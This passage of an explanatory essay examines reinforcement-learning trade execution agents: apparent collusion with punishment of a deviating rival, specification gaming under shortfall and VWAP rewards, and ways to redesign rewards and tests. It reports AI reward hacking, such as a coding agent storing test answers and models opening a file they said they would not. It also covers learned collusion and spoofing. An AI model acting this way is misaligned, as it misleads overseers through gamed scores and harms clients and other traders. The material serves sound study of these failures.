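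Lillo and Macrì did not conclude that the agents were colluding. They used the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which colluding firms reward each other for keeping to an arrangement and punish departures from it. Their experiment did not test for punishment. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) likewise warns that profits above the competitive level do not establish collusion.

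Low joint costs are especially weak evidence of collusion in this game, because the even schedule that minimises joint cost also minimises the cost for an agent selling alone. Two agents trained separately, without a rival, could therefore achieve the lowest joint cost when placed in the same market.

The training method might also have favoured even selling, since the agents' random trials centred on an even pace. Lillo and Macrì checked this by centring the trials on the equilibrium schedule instead. The agents still moved away from that schedule towards even selling, on average. When Lillo and Macrì trained one agent against a rival that always followed the equilibrium schedule, the agent learned that schedule too. The shift towards even selling therefore seems to depend on both agents learning at once.

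### Does memory matter?

Koulouris and Campajola (May 2026) repeated the experiment with several changes in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*. Their agents traded simultaneously, whereas Lillo and Macrì chose at random who went first at each step. Random trials covered all feasible quantities. In the main version, temporary impact depended on both agents' sales, while in the earlier study each agent's temporary impact depended only on its own sales. Both conventions are defensible. *A Mean-Field Game of Market Entry* (2024) justifies using only an agent's own trades by arguing that different traders never take shares from the market at exactly the same time.

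Koulouris and Campajola then varied what the agents could use while selling.

| Information the agent could use during the order | Result in the main version |
|---|---|
| None, because it fixed its whole schedule in advance | Equilibrium |
| Time, own remaining shares and current price | Close to equilibrium |
| The same, with a network designed to use the price more | Mostly close to equilibrium |
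| The same, plus earlier prices and its own earlier trades | Often cheaper than equilibrium for both agents |

The paper concludes that agents need memory of the current order to reach stable outcomes below the equilibrium cost. An agent can infer little about a rival from a single price because many different sequences of sales can lead to it. After training on up to 60,000 orders, the agents with memory had outcomes between the equilibrium and the even schedule.

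The conclusion depends heavily on which schedule is taken as the equilibrium. The main version derives its benchmark from a continuous market and then divides it into ten steps. With the study's parameters, this benchmark costs each agent $13.66, against $13.00 for the even schedule. Solving the ten-step game directly gives a faster schedule that costs $14.14. Agents close to the benchmark were therefore already paying less than they would in the ten-step equilibrium, even without memory.

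The reward, as printed, also charges each agent twice for the temporary impact of its own sales, which encourages slower selling. In the equilibrium under that reward, each agent's cost is $13.34, which is between the costs of the benchmark and the even schedule. The costs of the agents with memory were also in that range, so those agents may simply have been competing under a reward that differed slightly from shortfall.

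Another result in the same study shows how easily this can happen. When temporary impact depended only on an agent's own sales, agents that fixed their schedules in advance paid less than the equilibrium benchmark, although they could not react to each other. Their schedules were almost identical to the equilibrium of the main version.

### A test for punishment

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), the October study, avoids both problems. Its reward has no double charge, and its benchmark is the equilibrium of the ten-step game itself, with agents that can react to events. The agents again had memory of the current order, but they were trained with a different method, proximal policy optimisation, which let them choose any quantity. After training on 40,000 orders, both agents in all ten pairs paid less than in equilibrium but more than with even selling.

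Koulouris and Campajola wanted to find out what kept the agents from racing, so they first looked for a profitable way to cheat. They trained a new agent against an opponent that followed the pairs' average schedule regardless of what the new agent did, and the new agent found a cheaper schedule. They then went back to the original pairs and forced one agent to make the first trade of that schedule before returning to its own policy.

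The other agent responded by selling more in steps two to five. This lowered the price while the cheating agent still held shares, and cost the cheating agent more than it had gained by cheating. The punishing agent's own average cost barely changed. Other schedules would have cost it less and done less harm to its rival, so its learned response was not simply the best one for its own score. Koulouris and Campajola conclude that the evidence supports a collusive interpretation.

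This is much better evidence than low costs alone, but it covers a narrow case. The punishment exceeded the gain from cheating in all 10,000 comparisons, which came from 500 test orders for each pair and role. Because prices had almost no random movement, repeated orders gave nearly identical results, so there were effectively about 20 comparisons. The extra sales were also tiny, at most about a tenth of a share per step from an order of 100. The test covered only one altered first trade, so an agent that kept cheating throughout the order might still gain overall.

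In a real market, an agent would struggle to notice such a departure. In this model, the two agents' sales together lower the price by 2%, while random movements typically change it by only about 0.3% over the whole order, even at Lillo and Macrì's highest volatility. A real order of 1% of daily volume has an impact of 0.2%, against a daily volatility of 2%.

All these pairs also used the same algorithm and began learning at the same time. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an earlier study in which prices seemed to rise above the competitive level only when both conditions held. That study concluded that such outcomes are exceedingly unlikely in financial markets. Brokers that build their agents separately would not normally meet either condition, although brokers that buy the same software might.

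### Who pays for the agents' savings?

So far we have counted only the two funds' costs on a single order. In the two-period example, selling evenly saves the funds a total of $100 compared with the equilibrium, and the investors who buy their shares pay that $100. The morning price is also 1 cent higher, which helps anyone else selling then and hurts anyone else buying. The price ends the day at $49.94 either way. A regulator who counts everyone's gains and losses would treat these effects as transfers between traders.

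An ordinary sellers' cartel raises prices by selling less, so some worthwhile trades never happen. Colluding execution agents must still sell their whole orders, and they lower their trading costs by putting less pressure on the price early in the day. Kearns and Shi suggest that exchanges might make trading cheaper by providing some light coordination.

Lillo and Macrì see a possible harm in slower price discovery. If the funds are selling because they have bad news about the company, selling at an even pace keeps the price too high for longer, and investors who buy in the morning overpay. But if the funds only need cash, the rapid price fall at equilibrium is a distortion, and selling at an even pace reduces it. The harm therefore depends on how much information the orders contain.

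*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a clearer case, studied by Dou and colleagues, in which speculators trained by reinforcement learning earn collusive profits by reacting too weakly to their private information. As a result, prices contain less information and the market becomes less liquid. Unlike these speculators, who choose how much to trade, an execution agent can choose only when to trade.

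Slower selling can also harm the funds themselves if impact fades. Suppose that, in the same example, half of the morning's impact disappears before the afternoon. In equilibrium, each agent sells about 16,700 shares in the morning and has a shortfall of $1,133, compared with $1,125 if both sell evenly. Even selling saves the two funds about $17 together, but it leaves the closing price about 0.17 cents lower because more of the sales are recent. If each fund sells another 30,000 shares evenly the next day, and impact fades during that day but not overnight, the lower price costs them about $75 together, which neither day's score includes.

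These experiments cannot show whether other traders lose, because an impact formula represents everyone except the two agents. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) argues that the traders who supply liquidity in modern markets are strategic and adaptive. A suitable test would include such traders and run the same pairs of orders twice with the same random news, once with the agents following the equilibrium and once with them following their learned policies.

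Researchers would then have to record what other buyers and sellers paid and received, how quickly prices reflected the news, and how many shares market makers offered and at what spread. They would also need prices after the orders ended. If other buyers lost only what the agents and other sellers gained, and prices and liquidity were no worse, coordination would only have transferred money between traders.

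Measuring this in real markets would require records that identify every trading account, like the Tokyo data behind the square-root law. One trader's records are not enough, as Cordoni and Lillo (2022) show in *Transient impact from the Nash equilibrium of a permanent market impact game*. In their model, all impact is permanent, and a seller trades against an arbitrageur who exploits the price moves the seller causes. An observer who sees only the seller's trades would conclude that impact fades, because the arbitrageur's trades also move the price. A broker studying only its own orders could likewise mistake another agent's reaction for a property of the market.

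## Whether this is specification gaming

AI researchers have collected many cases of learned agents that score well without doing what their designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead.

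Applying this definition requires knowing what the designers intended. Unless stated otherwise, the true objective below is to minimize the investor's total cost over all its orders.

### Two policies for a five-day purchase

Skalse and colleagues replace the intended outcome with a second reward function, which makes the definition exact. A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if the agent could follow two policies, π and π′, such that:

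J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the expected total reward. A change from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers what the designers care about.

Suppose the fund that buys $5 million of a stock on each of five days has an agent that could follow either of two policies. As before, impact doesn't fade during the week.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in each daily report | 13 bp | 12 bp |
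| Impact each order leaves in the price | 10 bp | 14 bp |
| Average cost from Monday's arrival price | 33 bp | 40 bp |

B has the better score and the higher true cost, so the pair is hackable. Over the week, B lowers the reported cost by $2,500 but costs the fund an extra $17,500. In this example, the true cost is the reported cost plus twice the impact each order leaves behind. A policy that cuts the reported cost by 1 basis point therefore harms the fund if it leaves more than half a basis point of extra impact.

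Whether a pair of reward functions is hackable depends on the market and on the available policies. In the Almgren–Chriss model, every schedule for the same quantity leaves the same permanent impact, so the schedules have the same ranking by shortfall as by total cost.

The pair of reported and true costs can also be safe when the agent has only a few policies to choose from. Suppose policy C has a reported cost of 16 bp and leaves 11 bp, for a true cost of 38 bp, and policy D has a reported cost of 20 bp and leaves 10 bp, for a true cost of 40 bp. If the agent must choose among A, C and D, reported cost and true cost rank the policies in the same order. But if the agent may also choose between A and D by coin toss each week, this mixture has an average reported cost of 16.5 bp and a true cost of 36.5 bp. The pair is then hackable, because C has a lower reported cost than the mixture but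 a higher true cost.

Learning algorithms commonly adjust the probabilities of actions, so they can choose from a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable (raising one never lowers the other) only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This holds even if the agent is limited to policies with nearly the best proxy score.

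But in the coin-toss example, an agent trained on the reports would still choose A, which is also the cheapest policy for the fund. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues also consider it too restrictive. Their alternative applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as current practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the condition for hacking as:

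J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

Here π*_proxy is the policy with the best proxy score and π_ref is the reference policy. If A is the broker's usual schedule and B has the best proxy score, B fails this test because it costs the fund 40 bp, compared with 33 bp for A.

Whether a schedule counts as hacking can depend on the reference schedule it is compared with. In the earlier two-day example, the schedule with the lowest shortfall cost the fund 30.0 bp on average. Leaving out Monday's large closing purchase lowered that to 27.8 bp, while buying evenly on both days would cost about 30.2 bp under the same assumptions. The lowest-shortfall schedule is therefore hacking compared with the 27.8 bp schedule, but narrowly avoids that label compared with even buying. A broker that only wants to know whether training made things worse could reasonably use even buying as its reference, but a fund that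 wants to know how much it could have saved needs a better reference.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Neither definition explains why a score and a goal diverge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and all four can affect execution benchmarks.

The regressional variant comes from noise, because selecting the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose the true costs of a broker's agents differ with a standard deviation of 1 bp, and the broker measures each agent on 1,000 all-day orders, with a standard error of 3.7 bp. An agent that looks 7 bp cheaper than average is likely to be only about 0.5 bp cheaper. Choosing that agent does no harm, but the broker gains less than it expects.

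El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a measure further is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. When a broker chooses among finished agents, luck in market prices probably leads to the weak form, because that luck is unrelated to how the agents trade.

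Training on noisy rewards can do more damage, because the agent may learn the noise. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun et al., 2026) trained a language model to pick Chinese stocks, rewarding it for the portfolio's return relative to an index over the next ten days. On four later months of Chinese data, the trained model earned 37.62% and the untrained one earned 32.60%. On US stocks over the same months, the trained model earned 12.63% and the untrained one earned 16.90%. A second language model judged the written reasoning and put the hallucination rate on the Chinese data at 1.9% before training and 22.5% after.

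Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised recent winners and invented reasons for buying them. The hallucination figures support this better than the US returns do. The untrained model's US return had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across runs, roughly the size of the gap between its return and the trained model's. A model trained only on Chinese stocks might also do worse in the US because the markets differ.

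That last explanation would be an example of the extremal variant, in which a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions fails outside them. In execution, this happens with unusually large orders. If a fund buys 1% of a day's volume and then stops, a reported slippage of 13 bp covers its whole cost. If it buys the same amount on each of 20 days, the square-root law puts the average cost at about 60 bp, but the daily reports still show only 13 bp. Applying the law to a 20-day order is also a risky extrapolation. The agent doesn't choose how much to buy, but a fund that trusts the reports may buy more than it should. An agent can also create unusual conditions itself, for example by buying in bursts that rarely occur in the data behind its simulator.

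In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the causal variant, a planner who builds many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind enough to invalidate the measurements used to choose the site, even if the planner understands the relationship perfectly. A VWAP agent's purchases similarly raise the VWAP. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. That assumption can hold for the arrival price within a single order, but it fails over five orders because Monday's purchases raise Tuesday's arrival price.

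The adversarial variant involves other parties with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly invented story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, until people began breeding cobras for the reward. A bank responds to its incentive in the same way when it ends a share buyback early because its fee depends on the average price up to that date. The variant also includes traders who notice a fund's daily purchases and buy ahead of them, although nobody gave these traders an incentive scheme.

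A trained agent that raises the VWAP fits two of these categories. The failure is causal if the agent counts as the broker's tool, and adversarial if it counts as a separate party whose only goal is its reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the four variants to language models. It treats adversarial effects as unlikely in its own results, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but as entirely plausible in later systems.

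### Cases from other learned agents

The best-known older case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to win the race and rewarded it with the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, recount how the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It did not finish the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

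Two less famous cases in their collection are closer to execution. In one, StarCraft II agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that repaired themselves. The agents learned to leave these units alive so that they could damage the shields again after they recovered. In the two-day purchase, Tuesday's score also benefits from a recovery, because the price falls back from Monday's impact while the agent is buying. But the StarCraft agents went through the whole cycle in training. An execution agent whose training episodes end with each order never reaches Tuesday, so it can't learn to exploit the recovery.

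The other case, from a method called PAIRED, resembles a VWAP reward. Two agents attempted the same robot-control task while a third applied forces to the robot. The third agent was rewarded for the gap between the first agent's score and the second's, and it learned to make the task easier for the first and much harder for the second. The researchers did not fully establish how it told the two agents apart. An agent graded against VWAP is also rewarded for a gap, and it can widen that gap by making others pay more.

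Language-model agents provide newer evidence on a larger scale. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination and added no new requirements. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

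On one task, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The agent produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. An earlier attempt in the same run had been a real compiler.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |

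The search procedure chose the table because it selected programs by their visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The daily execution report has the same weakness, since it assesses each order separately while the fund pays the combined cost. Zhao and colleagues' measure can't always separate gaming from lack of skill, though, because combining features is hard and a program may fail the hidden tests for that reason alone.

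The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though the relationship was weak (R² = 0.21).

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings and counted an action as gaming if it scored highly and the developers or users did not intend it. In one setting, a customer-service model had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. Leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones counted as gaming. A trader who works only the favourable orders on a list improves their average in the same way.

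The paper also compares four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model is the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent in the second model. The average increase was much larger in coding settings than elsewhere, perhaps because coding made up much of the training.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten categories of task. Most tasks included a planted clue that led to something the agent shouldn't use, such as a colleague's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate (11.2%) and Grok 4.7 the highest (77.9%). In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

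Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than newer agents did and acted on fewer of those they found. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found smaller gaps in more capable models. These results are compatible, since a model that programs better is more likely to write software that works, and a more resourceful agent is more likely to find a planted file.

These results are weak evidence about what an execution agent would do. A language model can search a computer for the answer key, but de Witt and Pakkanen's agents could only choose among nine trading speeds. The comparison with the compiler is more useful because selecting programs by their visible score was enough to replace a partly working program with a useless one, and this doesn't depend on the agent understanding that it is taking a test.

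### When the score is part of the goal

Shortfall is a component of the investor's total cost, not just a correlate of it, because each basis point of slippage is money the fund has paid. In the boat race, hitting targets has no value to someone who wants the boat to win. If two trading policies leave the same impact in the price, the one with the lower shortfall is better for the fund. Much of what an agent gains by optimising shortfall can therefore be genuine, which is the best argument against treating the execution case like the boat race.

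But a score can be part of the goal and still be a bad target. The visible tests were part of the compiler's specification, too. Skalse and colleagues give a simpler example of a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts two of the rooms, that reward and the true one are unhackable as a pair, because any plan that scores higher cleans at least as many rooms. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

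Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. The score easily meets this test for an investor who buys once and never trades the stock again, because there are no later trading costs to omit. In the five-day purchase under policy A, the reports omit 20 of the 33 bp, more than they include.

Skalse and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising only some of the relevant features can, under certain conditions, make the true reward arbitrarily low. The omission can't cause unlimited damage if an execution agent must buy a fixed quantity, unless it may also sell, because the impact a buy-only agent leaves can't exceed the impact it caused.

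These arguments don't apply to VWAP, which can reward an agent for raising the market price. The investor doesn't want that at all, so the VWAP score is more like the boat's score.

### When somebody else pays

Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, an agent games its specification only if it fails to achieve the intended outcome. If an agent lowers its client's total cost and only other traders lose money, the client may have received what it wanted. When the two selling agents in the earlier example avoid racing each other, their funds save $100 at the buyers' expense, and neither agent has gamed its objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists avoiding side effects and reward gaming as separate problems. A loss to other traders fits better under side effects, though even that label may be too strong for an ordinary transfer between a buyer and a seller.

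Learned spoofing is harder to classify. The agent's owner profits, but a client who asks for a low price presumably also expects the broker to trade lawfully. Phan and colleagues treat such unstated expectations as binding, because an interviewer who expects independent work doesn't have to list every form of cheating. They add that consulting an existing proof can be acceptable when answering an ordinary request but cheating in a test of ability. By this standard, spoofing is gaming if the designers wanted honest execution but nobody thought to write that into the reward.

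If the designer were happy for the agent to spoof, the same behaviour would be obedience rather than specification gaming, even though other traders would lose just as much. The definition concerns the relation between an agent and the people it works for, and an agent can serve them perfectly while seriously harming others. Market rules have to deal with that harm in either case.

Costs to the broker's other clients fall between these cases. An agent that imposes them fulfills the objective of the client whose order it is trading but games the broker's objective, because the broker meant to serve all its clients.

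A regulator could define specification gaming broadly enough to call every execution reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports this reading, since they conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values. The same is true of rewards for cleaning a kitchen or winning a race, so the theorem is little help in judging execution rewards in particular.

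### When the same investor pays later

Policy B is a clear case of specification gaming if the fund wanted to buy its whole position cheaply. The fund that receives the better reports also pays the higher prices, so the policy can't be defended as serving its owner.

Whether B gamed the specification depends on the fund's intentions as well as the literal specification, and no fund would knowingly pay $17,500 to make its reports look $2,500 better. A broker might reply that its contract covers one order at a time and that B met its terms, but this shows only that B satisfied the literal specification. The fund may share the blame, since it chose to send a new order each morning. A single five-day order measured from Monday's arrival price would have included all of these costs up to the last purchase on Friday.

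The definition doesn't require an agent to know what its designers wanted. The Lego arm, for example, had no concept of stacking. B can therefore meet the definition, despite the objection that it exploits nothing because its agent found a cheaper way to fill an order and had no information about the next one. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum with welcome inventions, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. Where a solution falls depends on whether the specification was right.

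B would be a real improvement for an investor with only one order to fill, but an agent that can't see its clients' plans has to treat that investor and the five-day fund alike.

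## Changing the reward, the permitted actions and the tests

Sending one five-day order instead of five daily ones works only if the fund knows on Monday what it will want to buy by Friday. If it doesn't, a designer can estimate the missing cost and subtract it from the agent's reward.

### A charge for the impact left behind

At the end of each episode, the charge adds what the agent's residual impact will probably cost the client's later orders:

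reward = −(slippage in dollars + Σ r_k × E[V_k])

As before, r_k is the impact still in the price k days later, and E[V_k] is the amount the client is expected to buy that day. Harvey and colleagues' EFFS measure covers the same kind of cost. Nobody seems to have published a reward of exactly this form, so the numbers below are only an illustration. They show the charge on Monday's order in the five-day purchase, with $20 million still to buy, assuming the impact doesn't fade.

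| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's slippage | $6,500 | $6,000 |
| Charge for impact left in the price | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Total | $26,500 | $34,000 |

The charge turns B's $500 advantage over A into a $7,500 disadvantage. The forecast of later purchases can be rough, because B leaves 4 bp more impact than A, which gives A the better total whenever the fund expects to buy more than another $1.25 million.

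The fund may not want to tell its broker even that much, because a leak would raise its costs. The broker could instead assume that every client will buy the same further amount after each $5 million order, such as the earlier rough estimate of $7.7 million. The agent would then choose A for everyone, which would cost a client with a single order $500 and save the five-day fund $17,500 a week.

Errors in such forecasts can be expensive when the agent has more than two policies to choose from. *Unwinding Stochastic Order Flow* (2023) models a trading desk that receives a stream of orders and decides how fast to trade them in the market. When orders tend to be followed by more in the same direction, a 100% error in the parameter for this tendency more than doubles the desk's costs. Errors cost least when orders tend to reverse direction.

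The charge also gives the agent a new reason to trade in both directions. In the earlier two-day example, the fund paid 30.0 bp on average under the schedule with the lowest shortfall. An agent that pays the charge on Monday, and may also sell, would buy 112.5% of the order and sell 12.5% at the close. The sale lowers the price just before the fund's next purchase, and the fund's average cost falls to 27.5 bp. A regulator might well call that sale manipulation. Allowing the agent only to buy raises the average cost by just 0.1 bp, to 27.6 bp.

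A similar problem arises when the client plans to sell the next day. The charge is then negative and rewards a buying agent for pushing up the price before its client's sale. Designers could set a minimum charge of zero, but the score would then ignore a real saving.

The broker could include its other clients' expected purchases in E[V_k], so that the score would count the costs those clients bear. But the agent would then be trading one client's order using knowledge of another client's plans.

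### Several benchmarks in one reward

Many designers add reward terms that require no knowledge of the client. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023) describes rewards that combine trading cost with terms that approximate permanent impact or keep the agent close to an even schedule. It also assumes that permanent impact is proportional to order size, so deducting it from the reward would not change how the agent trades, as in the Almgren–Chriss model.

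Another option is to reward the agent on both the arrival price and VWAP, as de Witt and Pakkanen did in their four-term reward. The table shows the best schedules in the market of the two-day example, if the agent may sell and the fund uses the same agent on both days. (The calculation leaves the agent's own shares out of the VWAP.)

| Benchmark | Bought at the open / during the day / at the close | Cost of a single order | Margin over VWAP | Average cost over two days |
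|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival price | 25% / 50% / 25% | 20.0 bp | 0 bp | 30.0 bp |
| Both, equally weighted | 31% / 63% / 6% | 21.3 bp | 3.8 bp | 30.1 bp |
| VWAP | 37.5% / 75% / −12.5% | 25.0 bp | 5.0 bp | 31.8 bp |

With equal weights, the agent's schedule is halfway between the other two. That removes most of the damage that VWAP does to a single order, but hardly affects the cost of trading on both days. Even the best weighting would save the two-day fund only about 0.1 bp, because neither benchmark includes the price after the last trade.

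A reward term for keeping to an even schedule discourages bursts and large closing purchases. But an even schedule costs the two-day fund about 30.2 bp, so an agent that followed it closely would have given up the chance to improve and would still not have protected the second order.

### Limits on what the agent may do

Limits on the agent's actions are harder to get wrong because they don't require an impact model. The simplest limit is to let a buying agent place only buy orders, which prevents round trips and spoofing with sell orders.

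The agent can still exploit a benchmark by only buying. In the market used for the table, a VWAP agent that may not sell buys 37% of the order at the open and the rest steadily until 85% of the day has passed. It beats VWAP by 4.9 bp, and the investor pays 24.1 bp instead of 25.0.

A cap on the participation rate prevents very large single purchases, such as buying a quarter of the order at the close. It has to be tight to affect smaller orders. Under a cap of 10%, an agent with an order for 1% of the day's volume could still buy all of it within the last tenth of the day's trading. A cap of 2% would spread that order over at least half of the day's volume, but would leave the agent few decisions to make. Caps also allow faster trading when volume surges, as the selling program's volume target did in the 2010 flash crash.

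Requiring the agent to complete its order deals with the opportunity cost of unbought shares. Hafsi and Vittori point out that this requirement is hard to express in the standard reward, so they add a large penalty for unfinished orders. The penalty has to exceed anything the agent could save by stopping early. In the earlier example, the last 30,000 shares cost 25 cents a share more than the arrival price, so with a penalty of only 10 cents a share, the agent would have left them unbought.

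A strict completion rule can conflict with a cap on the agent's share of volume. Under a 10% cap, an order for 5% of the day's volume needs at least half of the day's trading, so an agent that starts with less than half remaining must break one of the two rules. If completion has priority, the agent buys heavily near the deadline and leaves the most price impact for the client's next order. It may also have to keep buying in a disorderly market. The client should be able to cancel in such cases, but the broker should still include the cancelled shares in the agent's score at the market price.

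### What a wrong impact model costs

None of these limits charges the agent for residual impact. Any such charge must rely on an impact model, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the order.

A rough model of how much impact remains is sometimes enough. In the two-day example, leaving out Monday's large closing purchase adds 2.2 bp to Monday's slippage and lowers the impact left in the price by 13.3 bp. On average, half of that impact remains when the fund buys on Tuesday. A charge for that impact would favour the better schedule as long as the model's estimate of the remaining share was above one sixth.

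Other decisions are more sensitive. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) studies a trader who uses a price forecast to decide how much to buy. In its model, impact is proportional to recent trading raised to the power c, and the effect of each trade fades over a time τ. The paper fits this model to about 190,000 futures orders that Capital Fund Management (CFM) traded between 2012 and 2022, and estimates c at 0.48 and τ at 0.2 days.

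The data determine c much more precisely than τ. Setting c to 1 halves the model's R², while a tenfold error in τ lowers it by less than 2%. Both parameters still affect profit. A trader who sets c too high overestimates the cost of large trades, so they trade too little and earn less than they could. If they set c too low, they trade too much and can lose money even if the forecast is right.

Suppose the forecast loses its value over about a day. According to the paper's approximate formula, a trader who sets τ to 0.02 days instead of the correct 0.2 still earns about 94% of the possible profit. A trader who sets it to 2 days loses about 14 times the possible profit, although the three values are hard to tell apart from the data.

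It is less certain which error is dangerous, assuming that impact fades too fast or assuming that it fades too slowly. Hey and colleagues warn against assuming that it fades too fast, but in their formula a longer τ means slower fading. The formula applies to a trader who keeps adjusting until the actual impact reaches the planned level. A trader who follows a fixed plan instead could lose money by assuming that impact fades too fast, because they would plan to buy too much.

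An execution agent with a fixed order can't buy too much in total, so a wrong model should cost it less. The fund is more exposed if it uses the same model to decide how much to order. Hey and colleagues recommend choosing, within the margin of error, parameters that lead to more cautious trading. For an end-of-episode charge, that would mean assuming impact lasts longer, at some cost to clients who place only one order.

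Public data can help with part of the estimate. Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2017), in *The short-term price impact of trades is universal*, compared CFM's trades with those of the rest of the market and found no significant difference in the size of their impact or in how it changed over time. This supports fitting a short-term model to anonymous trades, but it provides little evidence about the impact that remains in the price several days later, which matters most for the charge.

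### Separating impact from forecasts

Impact models can also be wrong because investors tend to buy when they expect the price to rise. The Risk.net article *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models* points out that a model overstates impact if it attributes the whole rise to the purchase.

CFA Institute describes the opposite mistake, in which heavy buying is followed by rising prices and a model treats the buying as a forecast of the rise rather than its cause. An agent trained with such a model could learn to buy in response to price rises that its own purchases caused.

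Random trades separate the two effects because they are unrelated to any forecast, but they cost money and each one gives a very noisy measurement. *Buy-side quants of the year*, a Risk.net profile of Kevin Webster and Nicholas Westray, reports that CFM ran an experiment with random trades for a year.

Webster and Westray (2025), in *Getting More for Less*, combine a small number of random trades with the investor's ordinary trading records. They fit an impact model to the ordinary trades with regularisation, which limits the size of the model's coefficients. They then use the random trades only to choose how strong the regularisation should be. The ordinary trades supply enough data to keep the noise down.

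In their simulation, 250 random trades used in this way gave better results than 1,250 in a standard experiment. The simulator generated realistic orders, but the method had not been tested in live trading when Risk.net first described it. The method also can't recover information missing from the random trades. For example, if researchers record prices only up to the end of each trade, they learn nothing about residual impact on the following day.

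### Looking at prices after the order

A price reversal test checks whether the price falls back after a purchase. The part of the rise that disappears was probably the order's own impact, so the test can detect residual impact without a model.

Reversals are hard to measure because they are small compared with daily price movements. Based on figures from Bucci and colleagues, an order with a peak impact of 20 bp loses only about 2.6 bp of it between the first close and the next. If daily volatility is 2%, it takes about 23,000 independent orders to distinguish that fall from zero. The same volatility makes the next day's price a poor basis for the end-of-episode charge. With $20 million still to buy, an ordinary day's price movement would change the charge by about $400,000, while the true cost is $20,000.

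The agent may have pushed the price up even if the price doesn't fall back afterwards, because the client's later purchases can hide the decline and, as *Markets never forget* argues, impact can last.

### Scores the agent was not trained on

Designers can test an agent on measures left out of its training, much as *SpecBench* used hidden tests for coding agents. For an execution agent, these measures could include the share of the order it buys in the last ten minutes, or how often it cancels large orders.

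Another useful test is to run the agent in a simulator with a different impact formula. This would expose, for example, an agent that had learned to buy in bursts because de Witt and Pakkanen's formula makes bursts cheap. The test would miss any mistake that both simulators share, such as starting every order from a price unaffected by earlier trades.

These measures lose their value as checks if designers use them to choose between agents. A broker that tests 20 versions and keeps the one with the best result has made the test part of training, so it needs another measure to check that version.

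### Random assignment of live orders

The most convincing way to compare two agents is to assign real orders to them at random. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, analysed such an experiment at the hedge fund AHL. During 2016, AHL randomly assigned 2,271 orders in ten stock-index futures markets to either a human trader or an algorithm. The paper calls the two methods A and B without revealing which is which, to protect the firm's secrets.

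Method B cost 1.11 bp more per order (p = 0.010). It generally finished its orders much faster, often within 15 minutes. When each of the ten markets was tested separately, the cost difference was statistically significant in only two, and B was not significantly cheaper in any. Because the orders were short, the noise was low enough to detect a difference of 1 bp with about 2,300 orders.

Bojinov and Shephard also estimated that using B for one order changed the slippage of the next by −0.33 bp and of the one after that by −0.49 bp, but neither effect was statistically significant. If AHL measured each order's slippage from the price when that order started, these estimates leave out any impact from the previous order that was already in that price.

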